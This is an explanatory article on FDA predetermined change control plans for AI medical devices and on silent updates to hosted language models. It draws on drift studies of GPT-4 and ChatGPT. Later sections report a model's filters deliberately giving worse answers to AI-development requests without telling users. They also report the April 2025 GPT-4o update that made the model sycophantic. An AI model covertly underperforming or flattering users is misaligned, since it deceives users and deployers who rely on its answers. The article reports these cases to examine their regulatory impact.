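# FDA predetermined change control plans and silent updates to hosted language models

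## How medical devices and hosted language models change after release

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises together with a medical device, lists changes that the manufacturer can make later without applying to the agency again. The FDA proposed the approach for artificial intelligence (AI) software in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law for all devices in 2022.

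Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change after release. Many businesses that build on them, including some medical device makers, use a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company and is accessed over a network. The company that runs the model can change it, sometimes while keeping the same name and without telling customers what is different.

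### What the FDA authorises

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, meaning a particular medical purpose, with particular users and patients. US law treats a product as a medical device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Software can meet that definition on its own. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, lists the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution as evidence of the maker's intent, in addition to the maker's own statements.

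Two products can therefore share the same technology and still be different devices. The briefing gives the example of a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. Both could run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build many products. The foundation model itself generally has no medical purpose, so it is not a device. Software that only handles hospital administration is not a device either.

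A maker applies to the FDA through a marketing submission, and the type of submission depends mostly on risk. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into three classes, from class I (an elastic bandage, for example) to class III (devices that sustain life, among others). Many of the simplest need no submission at all. For the rest there are three main routes:

- A 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already on sale. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one.
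- A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no such forerunner. The FDA creates a new category for it.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. It is the strictest route, because the maker has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently and cannot rest the case on a comparison.

Lawyers distinguish between "clear", "approve" and "authorise". The FDA "clears" a device under a 510(k) and does not "approve" it, as Norden and Rosecrans (2022) point out in a training presentation. "Authorise" covers all three routes to market.

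### When a change needs a new submission

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), ordinarily requires the maker of a device on the 510(k) route to file a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it. Makers of high-risk devices must similarly file a supplement to their original approval.

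According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a significant effect can be a good one, so a maker that sets out to improve patients' results significantly will probably have to file a new 510(k). If the maker's own risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must file even when every later test goes as expected. Small changes also add up, because the maker has to compare each new version with the last one that the FDA cleared, rather than with the most recent one.

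Many software changes still don't need a new 510(k). For a patch that only strengthens security, or a repair that brings the software back to its cleared specification, the maker usually just has to keep a record in its files. In one of the agency's examples, a program cut a specimen's barcode number short at an invalid character, although the specification already covered such characters. The maker can fix that without a new 510(k). Adding a new type of measurement to a brain-wave monitor does need one, because an error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm may also need one, even if the maker claims the same performance as before.

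Makers improve machine learning products by retraining them, which alters the core algorithm every time. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, FDA wrote that it expected many changes to such devices to involve retraining on new data. It added that, under the existing guidance, those changes would be subject to review before release.

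In *AEGIS*, for example, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) trained a demonstration model, which is not sold, on public hospital data to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained it five times as they added batches of patients from the same hospital. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 0.723 at first and between 0.742 and 0.753 after the retrainings. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, stayed around 0.93.

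If a company sold this model under a 510(k) and retrained it every three months, it would have to submit a new 510(k) to the FDA at least 90 days before marketing each version. Each version would therefore wait about three months, and by then the next would be ready to submit. According to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the average 510(k) now runs to more than 1,000 pages. After five submissions, the model would catch at most three more cases in every hundred, and most of that gain came with the first retraining. It would make more commercial sense to save up changes or leave the model alone.

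Makers of AI medical devices have mostly left their models unchanged after release. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and Afdideh and colleagues describe those on the market as generally "locked", meaning that the software does not keep learning in use.

A regulator still has good reason to want a check between retraining and release. When the same researchers deliberately corrupted a large batch of training data, the retrained model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, so it missed more than half the cases. The PCCP moves part of that check earlier. Paulsen (2024) explained on the FDA's behalf, in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, that a PCCP covers planned changes that would otherwise need a further application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

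### How a hosted language model reaches its users

In the sepsis example, a single company would hold the model, the training data and the authorisation, whereas a hosted language model usually involves more than one organisation.

The provider, at the start of the chain, is the company that develops or serves the model and can change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known providers. Some sell access directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and many also sell through a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the names customers use to call its Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

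The next link is the deployer, the organisation that builds or runs a product on the model. A device maker is a deployer whose product is a medical device and who is accountable to the FDA for it. The last link is the end user, perhaps a nurse or a patient, who sees the deployer's product and may not know which model it uses.

A hypothetical tool suggests possible diagnoses from a doctor's notes. When the doctor enters the notes, the device maker's software adds instructions and sends everything to a second company's cloud platform, where a model trained by a third company produces a reply. The software then checks the reply and shows it to the doctor. Of the three companies, only the device maker has FDA authorisation. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA acknowledged that device makers may struggle to get detailed information about a foundation model's design, training methods and data.

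### The parts that can change

People speak of "the model" as if it were a single object. The reply that comes back is the joint product of several parts, and a company can change any one of them while leaving the others as they were:

- The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Retraining changes them.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text. Deployers normally write their own. In a provider's own chatbot, the provider writes it.
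- Safety filters screen requests and replies, and block some of them. A stricter filter can make a product refuse a question that it answered the day before.
- Routing determines which model, or which group of machines, handles a request. A provider might send questions that look easy to a cheaper model.
- Numerical precision is the amount of detail with which the computers store the weights and calculate with them. Lower precision saves money but rounds the results, and rounding can tip a close choice between two words.
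- The serving software converts each request into the form that the model reads, groups requests from many customers, and selects each next word from the probabilities that the model calculates.

Changes to the serving software may alter a hosted model's answers. In the forum post *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, AI safety researchers reported that models they had trained for their experiments gave different answers after a switch from one OpenAI interface to another. The differences recurred every time, even with the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, set to zero. The researchers suspected that the newer interface encoded prompts differently, but they could not confirm this because only OpenAI could see the cause.

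*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, which have version numbers and whose new releases developers test before adopting. A provider can change a hosted model's weights, safety policies or serving software without changing its network address, which Chishti and colleagues call a silent update. A deployer who notices odd behaviour cannot easily tell which of these changes is responsible. It may be none of them, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently without any update.

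The FDA has dealt with a milder version of this problem for years. In its 2017 guidance, it warns that changes to supporting software, such as a new compiler or driver, can alter how a device functions if the maker does not control them properly. The FDA also expects makers to know which versions of off-the-shelf software their devices contain. For a hosted model, a device maker can usually supply a model name, but how precisely that name identifies a version depends on the provider.

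### Snapshots and general model names

Every request to a hosted model includes the name of the model that should answer it. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. Others, called aliases, are general names that the provider can later point to a different version.

The name "chat-latest" is an open example of the second kind. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, it points to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and "the underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". OpenAI recommends a different model for products in regular use. Other general names make it less obvious that the underlying model can change. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and according to its *Changelog*, requests for plain "gpt-5.6" would go to one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The catalogue in OpenAI's *Models* also lists a single name, Daybreak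 Blue, for multiple "frontier general-purpose models".

A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic used to include dates in its snapshot names, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and the shorter "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the most recent dated version. Anthropic dropped the dates with the next generation, Claude 4.6, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same form as the old alias but refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that such names move to newer versions a common misconception.

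Even a true snapshot fixes only some of the parts listed above. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing name. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the step that selects each word), and it says updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic advises deployers to suspect one of these updates first if a stable model begins to act differently. However, it cannot know what counts as minor in every product its customers have built.

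Providers also retire snapshots. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" on April 1, 2027, and named a GPT-6 model as the replacement. A device maker that had built on that snapshot would have six months to move to a model with different weights, even if its product needed no improvement.

The FDA's rules on changes, including the PCCP, developed around companies that change their own devices. Such a company knows about a change in advance, can test it first, and can keep selling the old version if the results are bad. With a hosted model, the provider or the cloud platform makes the change, but the device maker holds the authorisation. The FDA holds the maker responsible for the device's continued safety even though the maker has given up control over part of the software. This raises the question of whether a plan for future changes can work when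 the company that signs it will not make them.

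## What a predetermined change control plan authorises

The FDA reviews a PCCP along with the device, so the manufacturer has to describe in advance the changes it plans to make and the tests they must pass.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA asked the public 18 questions about predetermined change control plans in its April 2019 discussion paper. At that stage, a plan had two main parts: a list of the changes the maker expected to make, and an "Algorithm Change Protocol" for making and testing them.

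The FDA began to authorise these plans before it had settled their details. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a PCCP. No statute mentioned PCCPs until December 29, 2022, when Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Under section 515C, a maker needs no new 510(k), and no supplement to a premarket approval, for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. Paulsen describes the section as "self-executing", so makers could submit plans without waiting for the FDA to write further regulations. Congress also attached some limits:

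- The device must stay within its intended use. On the 510(k) route, it must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device with which the maker compared it.
- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker cannot win authorisation for an inadequate product by promising to improve it later.
- The FDA may require particular labelling, minimum performance after each change, and a notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

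Section 515C refers to premarket approval and the 510(k), but not to De Novo requests. For De Novo requests, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency relies on its separate power to set special requirements for a new type of device, and these may include requirements for the plan.

Congress also required a company that seeks a 510(k) by comparing its device with an older one to use the version of the older device that the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under its plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA had never examined individually could become the standard for other companies' devices. An updated version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

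In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed five principles for these plans. Their *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) says a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should take account of the product's whole life. The first principle, which is the most concrete, limits a plan to specific changes within the original intended use and includes a way to detect a change that fails its tests and to stop or reverse it. The principles leave each country to run its own scheme, and the EU's AI Act has a separate rule on changes that a company sets out in advance.

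The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023, a final version on December 4, 2024, and another final version on August 18, 2025. The sequence has caused some confusion. For example, Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) calls the December text "initial guidance", although it was already final.

The August version appears to keep the December scheme. A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens has the same three-part plan and the same advice on labelling as the December text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the December text also had. The FDA's web page for *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has no list of changes, so there may be smaller differences in wording.

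Guidance of this kind is a recommendation. A manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute, or choose not to use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) at all. Paulsen called the PCCP "a fully optional mechanism" in FDA's industry webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

### The description of modifications

A plan under the guidance has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, the modification protocol specifies how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and the impact assessment covers their benefits and risks.

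The FDA recommends that makers list only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For each change, the maker gives its reasons and the performance it expects from the device afterwards. It also states how often it expects to issue updates and whether every copy of the device will receive the same updates. A maker that wants to adapt its software to individual hospitals has to explain which local conditions justify the difference.

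The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable:

- Better measured performance, for example from retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population.
- New or altered inputs, such as images from a different scanner, or the patient's age. The FDA also puts compatibility with updated operating systems and cloud infrastructure under this heading.
- Use in a particular group among the patients whom the device already serves, once the maker has enough data on that group.

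A maker can set clear limits in a plan without naming every future product. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that analyses images of skin lesions works with a single type of camera, and its maker wants to extend it to phones and tablets. The plan gives minimum specifications for the camera. Any phone that meets them can qualify, provided the software performs as well on it as before. A heat-sensing camera does not qualify, because the plan does not cover that technology.

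Some devices could update themselves as they receive new data. The FDA will consider plans for these automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers set limits on how much the software may change. Paulsen adds that the agency would probably also consider how the maker monitors performance at different sites and keeps the labelling up to date when no person approves each change.

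### The modification protocol

The modification protocol holds most of the technical commitments, under four headings.

Data management covers the collection and use of new data. The maker sets out which patients it will include, from how many sites, and how it will establish the correct answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. This answer may come from a laboratory test or from several doctors who examine the same image. The test data should represent the patients who will use the device and generally come from different sites than the training data.

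The maker also has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If they could see it, they might tune the model to those patients, and a good score would be little evidence that it works for others. Reusing the test data many times can cause a similar problem, because the developers learn something about it from each result. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

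For retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and which will stay fixed. The maker might adjust only the model's weights or also its architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), and should justify each architectural change. It also states what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence that the patients now using the device differ from those in the training data.

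In the performance evaluation part of the plan, the maker sets the tests, statistical methods and pass marks before a new version exists. The pass mark depends on the aim of the change. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker who wants to detect more abnormalities in shoulder scans must show that the new version is significantly better than the old. For the skin software on a new phone, equivalent performance is enough. The tests also cover any other specifications the change could have accidentally affected.

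The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to two percentage points. Five updates could each pass when compared with the previous version, but sensitivity could still fall by ten points in total. The maker would detect that drop by comparing the new version with the original.

If a version fails a test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

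Update procedures cover how the new version reaches devices, what the maker tells users, and how the maker monitors the new version's performance once it is in use. The FDA suggests that makers also consider whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

A maker has to link every change in the description to the methods that apply to it, and the FDA suggests a table for this purpose. The short table below gives hypothetical entries for the sepsis model in the previous section, if a company were to sell it.

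| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new patients to catch more cases | Records from three hospitals, plus a fourth hospital's records for testing only | New weights, same architecture | Significantly higher sensitivity, with specificity of at least 0.90 | Release notes and new performance figures in the instructions |
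| Accept results from a second brand of blood analyser | Samples from the same patients, measured on both analysers | None | Equivalent sensitivity and specificity with either analyser | A revised list of compatible analysers |

### The impact assessment

For each change, the maker compares the original device with a version that has only that change. It describes the benefits and risks, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol address them.

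It then addresses the combined effect of the changes. In the sepsis example, a more sensitive model and a new analyser might each be acceptable alone, but together they could produce too many false alarms if the new analyser's readings were less consistent. The FDA also wants to know how the changes would affect the rest of the device, including any hardware the software controls.

### Changes outside the plan

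Section 515C confines a plan to the device's intended use, so a maker cannot use one to give a product for doctors a different medical purpose. The FDA generally advises makers to keep to the existing indications for use as well, which describe in more detail which condition the device addresses and in which patients. The agency may make an exception for a narrow change, such as naming one more device that works with the product. In most other cases, it believes it could not judge in advance whether the device would still be safe and effective.

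In one of the FDA's examples, intensive care software analyses patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original.

In the first of two outcomes the FDA describes, the maker retrains and tests the model as agreed, false alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker then updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its own files and releases the new version.

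In the second case, sensitivity and false alarms are the same as before, but the maker notices that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this to the device's indications for use, but needs a new marketing submission because the plan included no methods for testing predictions. The planned tests measured only sensitivity and false alarms, so they would not have revealed the new ability.

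A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the maker does not follow the agreed method. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings includes retraining it for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so this change also needs a new submission.

### What the maker tells users

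The FDA recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised PCCP. Users should know that they may have to install updates, and that an update could alter the device's performance, its inputs or the way they use it.

After making a change, the maker should update the labelling with a description of the change, the device's current performance, and the data behind it. It should also explain how it will tell users about changes, for instance through a version history. It should not describe planned changes it has not yet made, because users could think the device already has them. If the labelling lists a change as in place when it is not, the FDA may treat the device as misbranded.

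Before any update, hospitals and patients can read about the plan in the summary the FDA publishes for each authorised device. The agency recommends that the summary include the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must achieve, and how users will be told about each change. Makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

A maker that follows its plan keeps the test results for each update in its own records and does not send them to the FDA for approval. If it later files a new submission for some other change, it should summarise the updates it has already made so that reviewers understand the current device, but the FDA does not intend to review those updates again.

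### What happens if the maker departs from the plan

If a maker does not or cannot follow its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the FDA. Here, those terms mean that the company is selling a device without the authorisation it needs, not that the device is contaminated or falsely labelled. The Act prohibits this, and the FDA can respond by, for example, seizing the devices or seeking an injunction.

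These penalties come from the statute, so they apply even though the guidance is only a recommendation. A maker can choose how to write its plan, but once the FDA has authorised it, significant changes outside the plan probably need a new submission. If the maker thinks a deviation is too small to matter, the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the deviation with the agency.

A maker can abandon a planned change or file a new submission for it. Amending the plan also generally requires a submission to the FDA, so a maker whose new model narrowly fails a test can't just lower the pass mark.

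The FDA also relies on the maker's quality system, the internal procedures and records the agency requires of device companies. If a company applying for premarket approval lacks adequate manufacturing controls, the FDA must refuse its plan. On the 510(k) route, the agency may withhold clearance of a plan in some cases where the company has a record of failing to comply.

### The Fibresolve update

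Fibresolve, a product of the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The disease is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related ones. When the scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical lung biopsy, which carries some risk of death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, with a PCCP.

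Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026). Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath), and combines the results of both networks. If any of these three is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

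This was more than routine retraining, since it brought in a new type of network and three new inputs. The researchers describe it as a single change that the plan had specified in advance. The plan also set the main criteria for accepting it:

- Sensitivity had to be above 30% and specificity above 80%, the same thresholds that version 1 had met.
- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than that of version 1.

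The second criterion is a non-inferiority test, a standard way to show that something new is not much worse than what it replaces. The researchers calculate the difference between the versions and its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The new version passes if the whole interval lies above −10 points. They based this margin on the uncertainty about version 1, whose sensitivity was 41.0% with a lower confidence limit of 31.0%.

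They ran both versions on the 300 patient records, from two US centres, that had supported the original authorisation. A panel of specialists had diagnosed the disease in 83 of the patients and had surgical tissue to examine for about 95% of all 300. IMVARIA had not trained either version on these patients.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
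|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met both criteria, but the gain was small. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled out 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. Among the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type Fibresolve is intended for, version 2 found one more of the 40 cases than version 1.

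The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The p-value of 1.00 that Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report for their own comparison matches a test of how many patients each version flagged as having the disease. Both flagged 63, so that test finds no difference, but it doesn't show which version was more accurate.

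The margin was also generous. If the results had been reversed, with version 2 finding three fewer cases than version 1, the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have passed. A PCCP can therefore permit a version that is probably slightly worse, if the FDA accepted a wide enough margin at the start.

When both versions are tested on the same patients, any difference in the results must come from the software. This also costs much less than a new clinical study. However, the researchers acknowledge that it is not a new, independent validation. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the results are weaker evidence about how the update performs with today's patients at other hospitals. Under the plan, IMVARIA did not have to send the FDA the results before releasing version 2.

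### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used this option. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found that of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The FDA has authorised these plans since 2020. Dabek and colleagues date the first one to the third quarter of 2023 because their sample began that year.

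Plans may have become more common since then. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, counted 12 plans among the 86 AI devices the agency authorised in the second quarter of 2026, about 14%. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and the consultancy may have counted devices differently from the researchers.

Dabek and colleagues also checked how much the available documents disclosed about each of the 43 plans:

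| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Overall, 72% reported all four. The FDA may have seen the parts missing from the rest, because it reviews the full plan and makers can keep some details confidential. But a hospital choosing a device has only the public documents, and for about one plan in four it could not find out how the maker would announce a change.

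Of the makers with a notification plan, 70% intended to change the labelling or instructions for use, but only 33% planned to show a notice in the software and 30% to write to users directly. Some planned to use more than one method. Users who already know how to operate a device may not reread its instructions, so they could easily miss a change made only to the labelling.

### Five conditions for the scheme to work

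The FDA can authorise a change before it exists because it can normally count on five things:

1. The company that holds the plan makes the change. IMVARIA developed the second version of Fibresolve itself, and could have kept selling the first if the second had failed its tests.
2. The company can describe the change in advance. The maker of the intensive care software could plan for fewer false alarms, but it did not foresee that its model would learn to predict instability.
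3. Tests can show that the change stayed within the agreed limits. For this the company needs the old version for comparison, data from suitable patients, and pass marks that it set beforehand.
4. The company tells the regulator and users about the change. The FDA sees the proposal before it authorises the device, and users can learn about each update from the labelling or a notice.
5. Someone can detect a departure from the plan, and the FDA can punish it. The company has to keep records of what it changed and how it tested the result, and it is legally responsible for the device it sells.

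## What changes behind an unchanged model name

A silent update occurs when a hosted model's behaviour changes under the same name and the deployer does not learn beforehand what will change. Accidental faults count as well as planned improvements, as do changes that are temporary or affect only some requests. An update is still silent if the provider explains it a month later, because deployers could not test their products first.

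In an announced release, the provider offers a new version under a new name, and the deployer can compare it with the old one before switching. When a provider retires a snapshot, the deployer has to switch, but it knows the date in advance and can test the replacement. Customers who use a name like "chat-latest" know that the model behind it will change, but not how, so each change is silent unless OpenAI describes it first.

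It is hard to tell a silent update from the ordinary randomness of a model's answers. Chishti and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function. The code it wrote one day passed all their tests, but the code it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding, and they suspected a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain the failure.

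Researchers can account for this randomness by measuring it first. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to two versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Two runs of the March 2023 version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

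### Causes of the known cases

New weights are the most obvious cause. *ChatLog* (2023), which tested ChatGPT repeatedly during 2023, found that the results moved in steps. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and results were then fairly stable until another jump between June and July. Random variation would not normally produce that pattern, so OpenAI had probably released new versions.

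A provider can also change a model's instructions or filters without changing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that recognised requests for help in developing advanced language models. When a filter caught such a request, the system deliberately gave a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic had mentioned this in the technical document published with the model, but *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company changed its approach within days because of criticism. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic would instead openly pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters were present at release, so this was not strictly an update, but a provider could add the same kind of filter to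 a model already in use without notifying deployers.

Changes in routing can send a request to a different model from the one the customer chose. In *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, a forum post from August 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that moved about 3% of exchanges in ChatGPT's Pro and Thinking modes to GPT-5.5-mini. Anthropic also deliberately routed some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, and according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

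Faults in the serving software can also damage a model's answers, as Anthropic found in 2025. But outsiders cannot identify the cause of many incidents. On August 14, 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Terra was sometimes returning malformed replies or unexpected content, including to API customers. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks outages, puts the duration at about 11 hours and gives no cause. In October, OpenAI's notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) at first told API customers only that the company was investigating "a potential issue". A device maker would not have known from this whether to expect slower replies or wrong ones.

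### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues carried out the best-known study of changes in a hosted model. OpenAI offered two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through its API, one from March 2023 and one from June. The researchers gave both versions the same questions on eight tasks and set the temperature to 0.1, so that chance had little influence on the wording. GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks were:

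| Task | What the researchers counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting numbers with a special property | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion polls | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | Code that worked exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
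| Questions that need several searches of Wikipedia | Correct answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two percentage points. The table's fall in direct answers to sensitive questions meant a safer model, because the researchers chose questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

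The first version of the study showed a larger drop because it tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 had identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Without doing any mathematics, a model can score 100% on such a test by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* When they tested the same models on 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, GPT-4 had been equally bad at the task all along, and only its usual guess had changed.

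Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own, which gave the figures in the table. The June score of 51.1% supports the critics, since a model that always answers "not prime" gets about half of a balanced test right. The March score of 84.0% is harder to explain by guessing. The choice of numbers may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes, most of which are divisible by two, three or five. The March version could probably recognise these easy cases.

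The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked both versions to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four, just enough for a yes or no. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its lead had come from writing out its reasoning.

The programming result shows most clearly that a model's behavior can change without a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code. These display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running, so a product that ran the code directly would have broken. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

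Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a model's abilities come mostly from its long initial training and change little afterwards, while later fine-tuning easily alters its behaviour. They accept that this distinction is little help to someone whose product has stopped working. A device maker is in the same position, because the FDA authorises a device for how it performs, not for what the underlying model could do with a better prompt.

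The medical exam is the closest of these tasks to a medical device. GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old errors and introduced new ones. These figures imply that 4% to 8% of answers went from right to wrong. A device maker that looked only at the overall score would have missed up to half of these new errors.

The study is limited as evidence of silent updates because it compares two dated snapshots. A deployer who had requested the March snapshot by name would have kept getting it until OpenAI retired it. Chishti and colleagues mistakenly cite the fall in working code as a change "without any version change". The study shows the change a deployer would see if they requested the model by a general name and the provider switched that name from one snapshot to the other.

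In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse. He thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, because developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the following year, all under the same name. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

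OpenAI updated the model with further reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to sample prompts, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI computes the score by weighting several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and likely to please the user.

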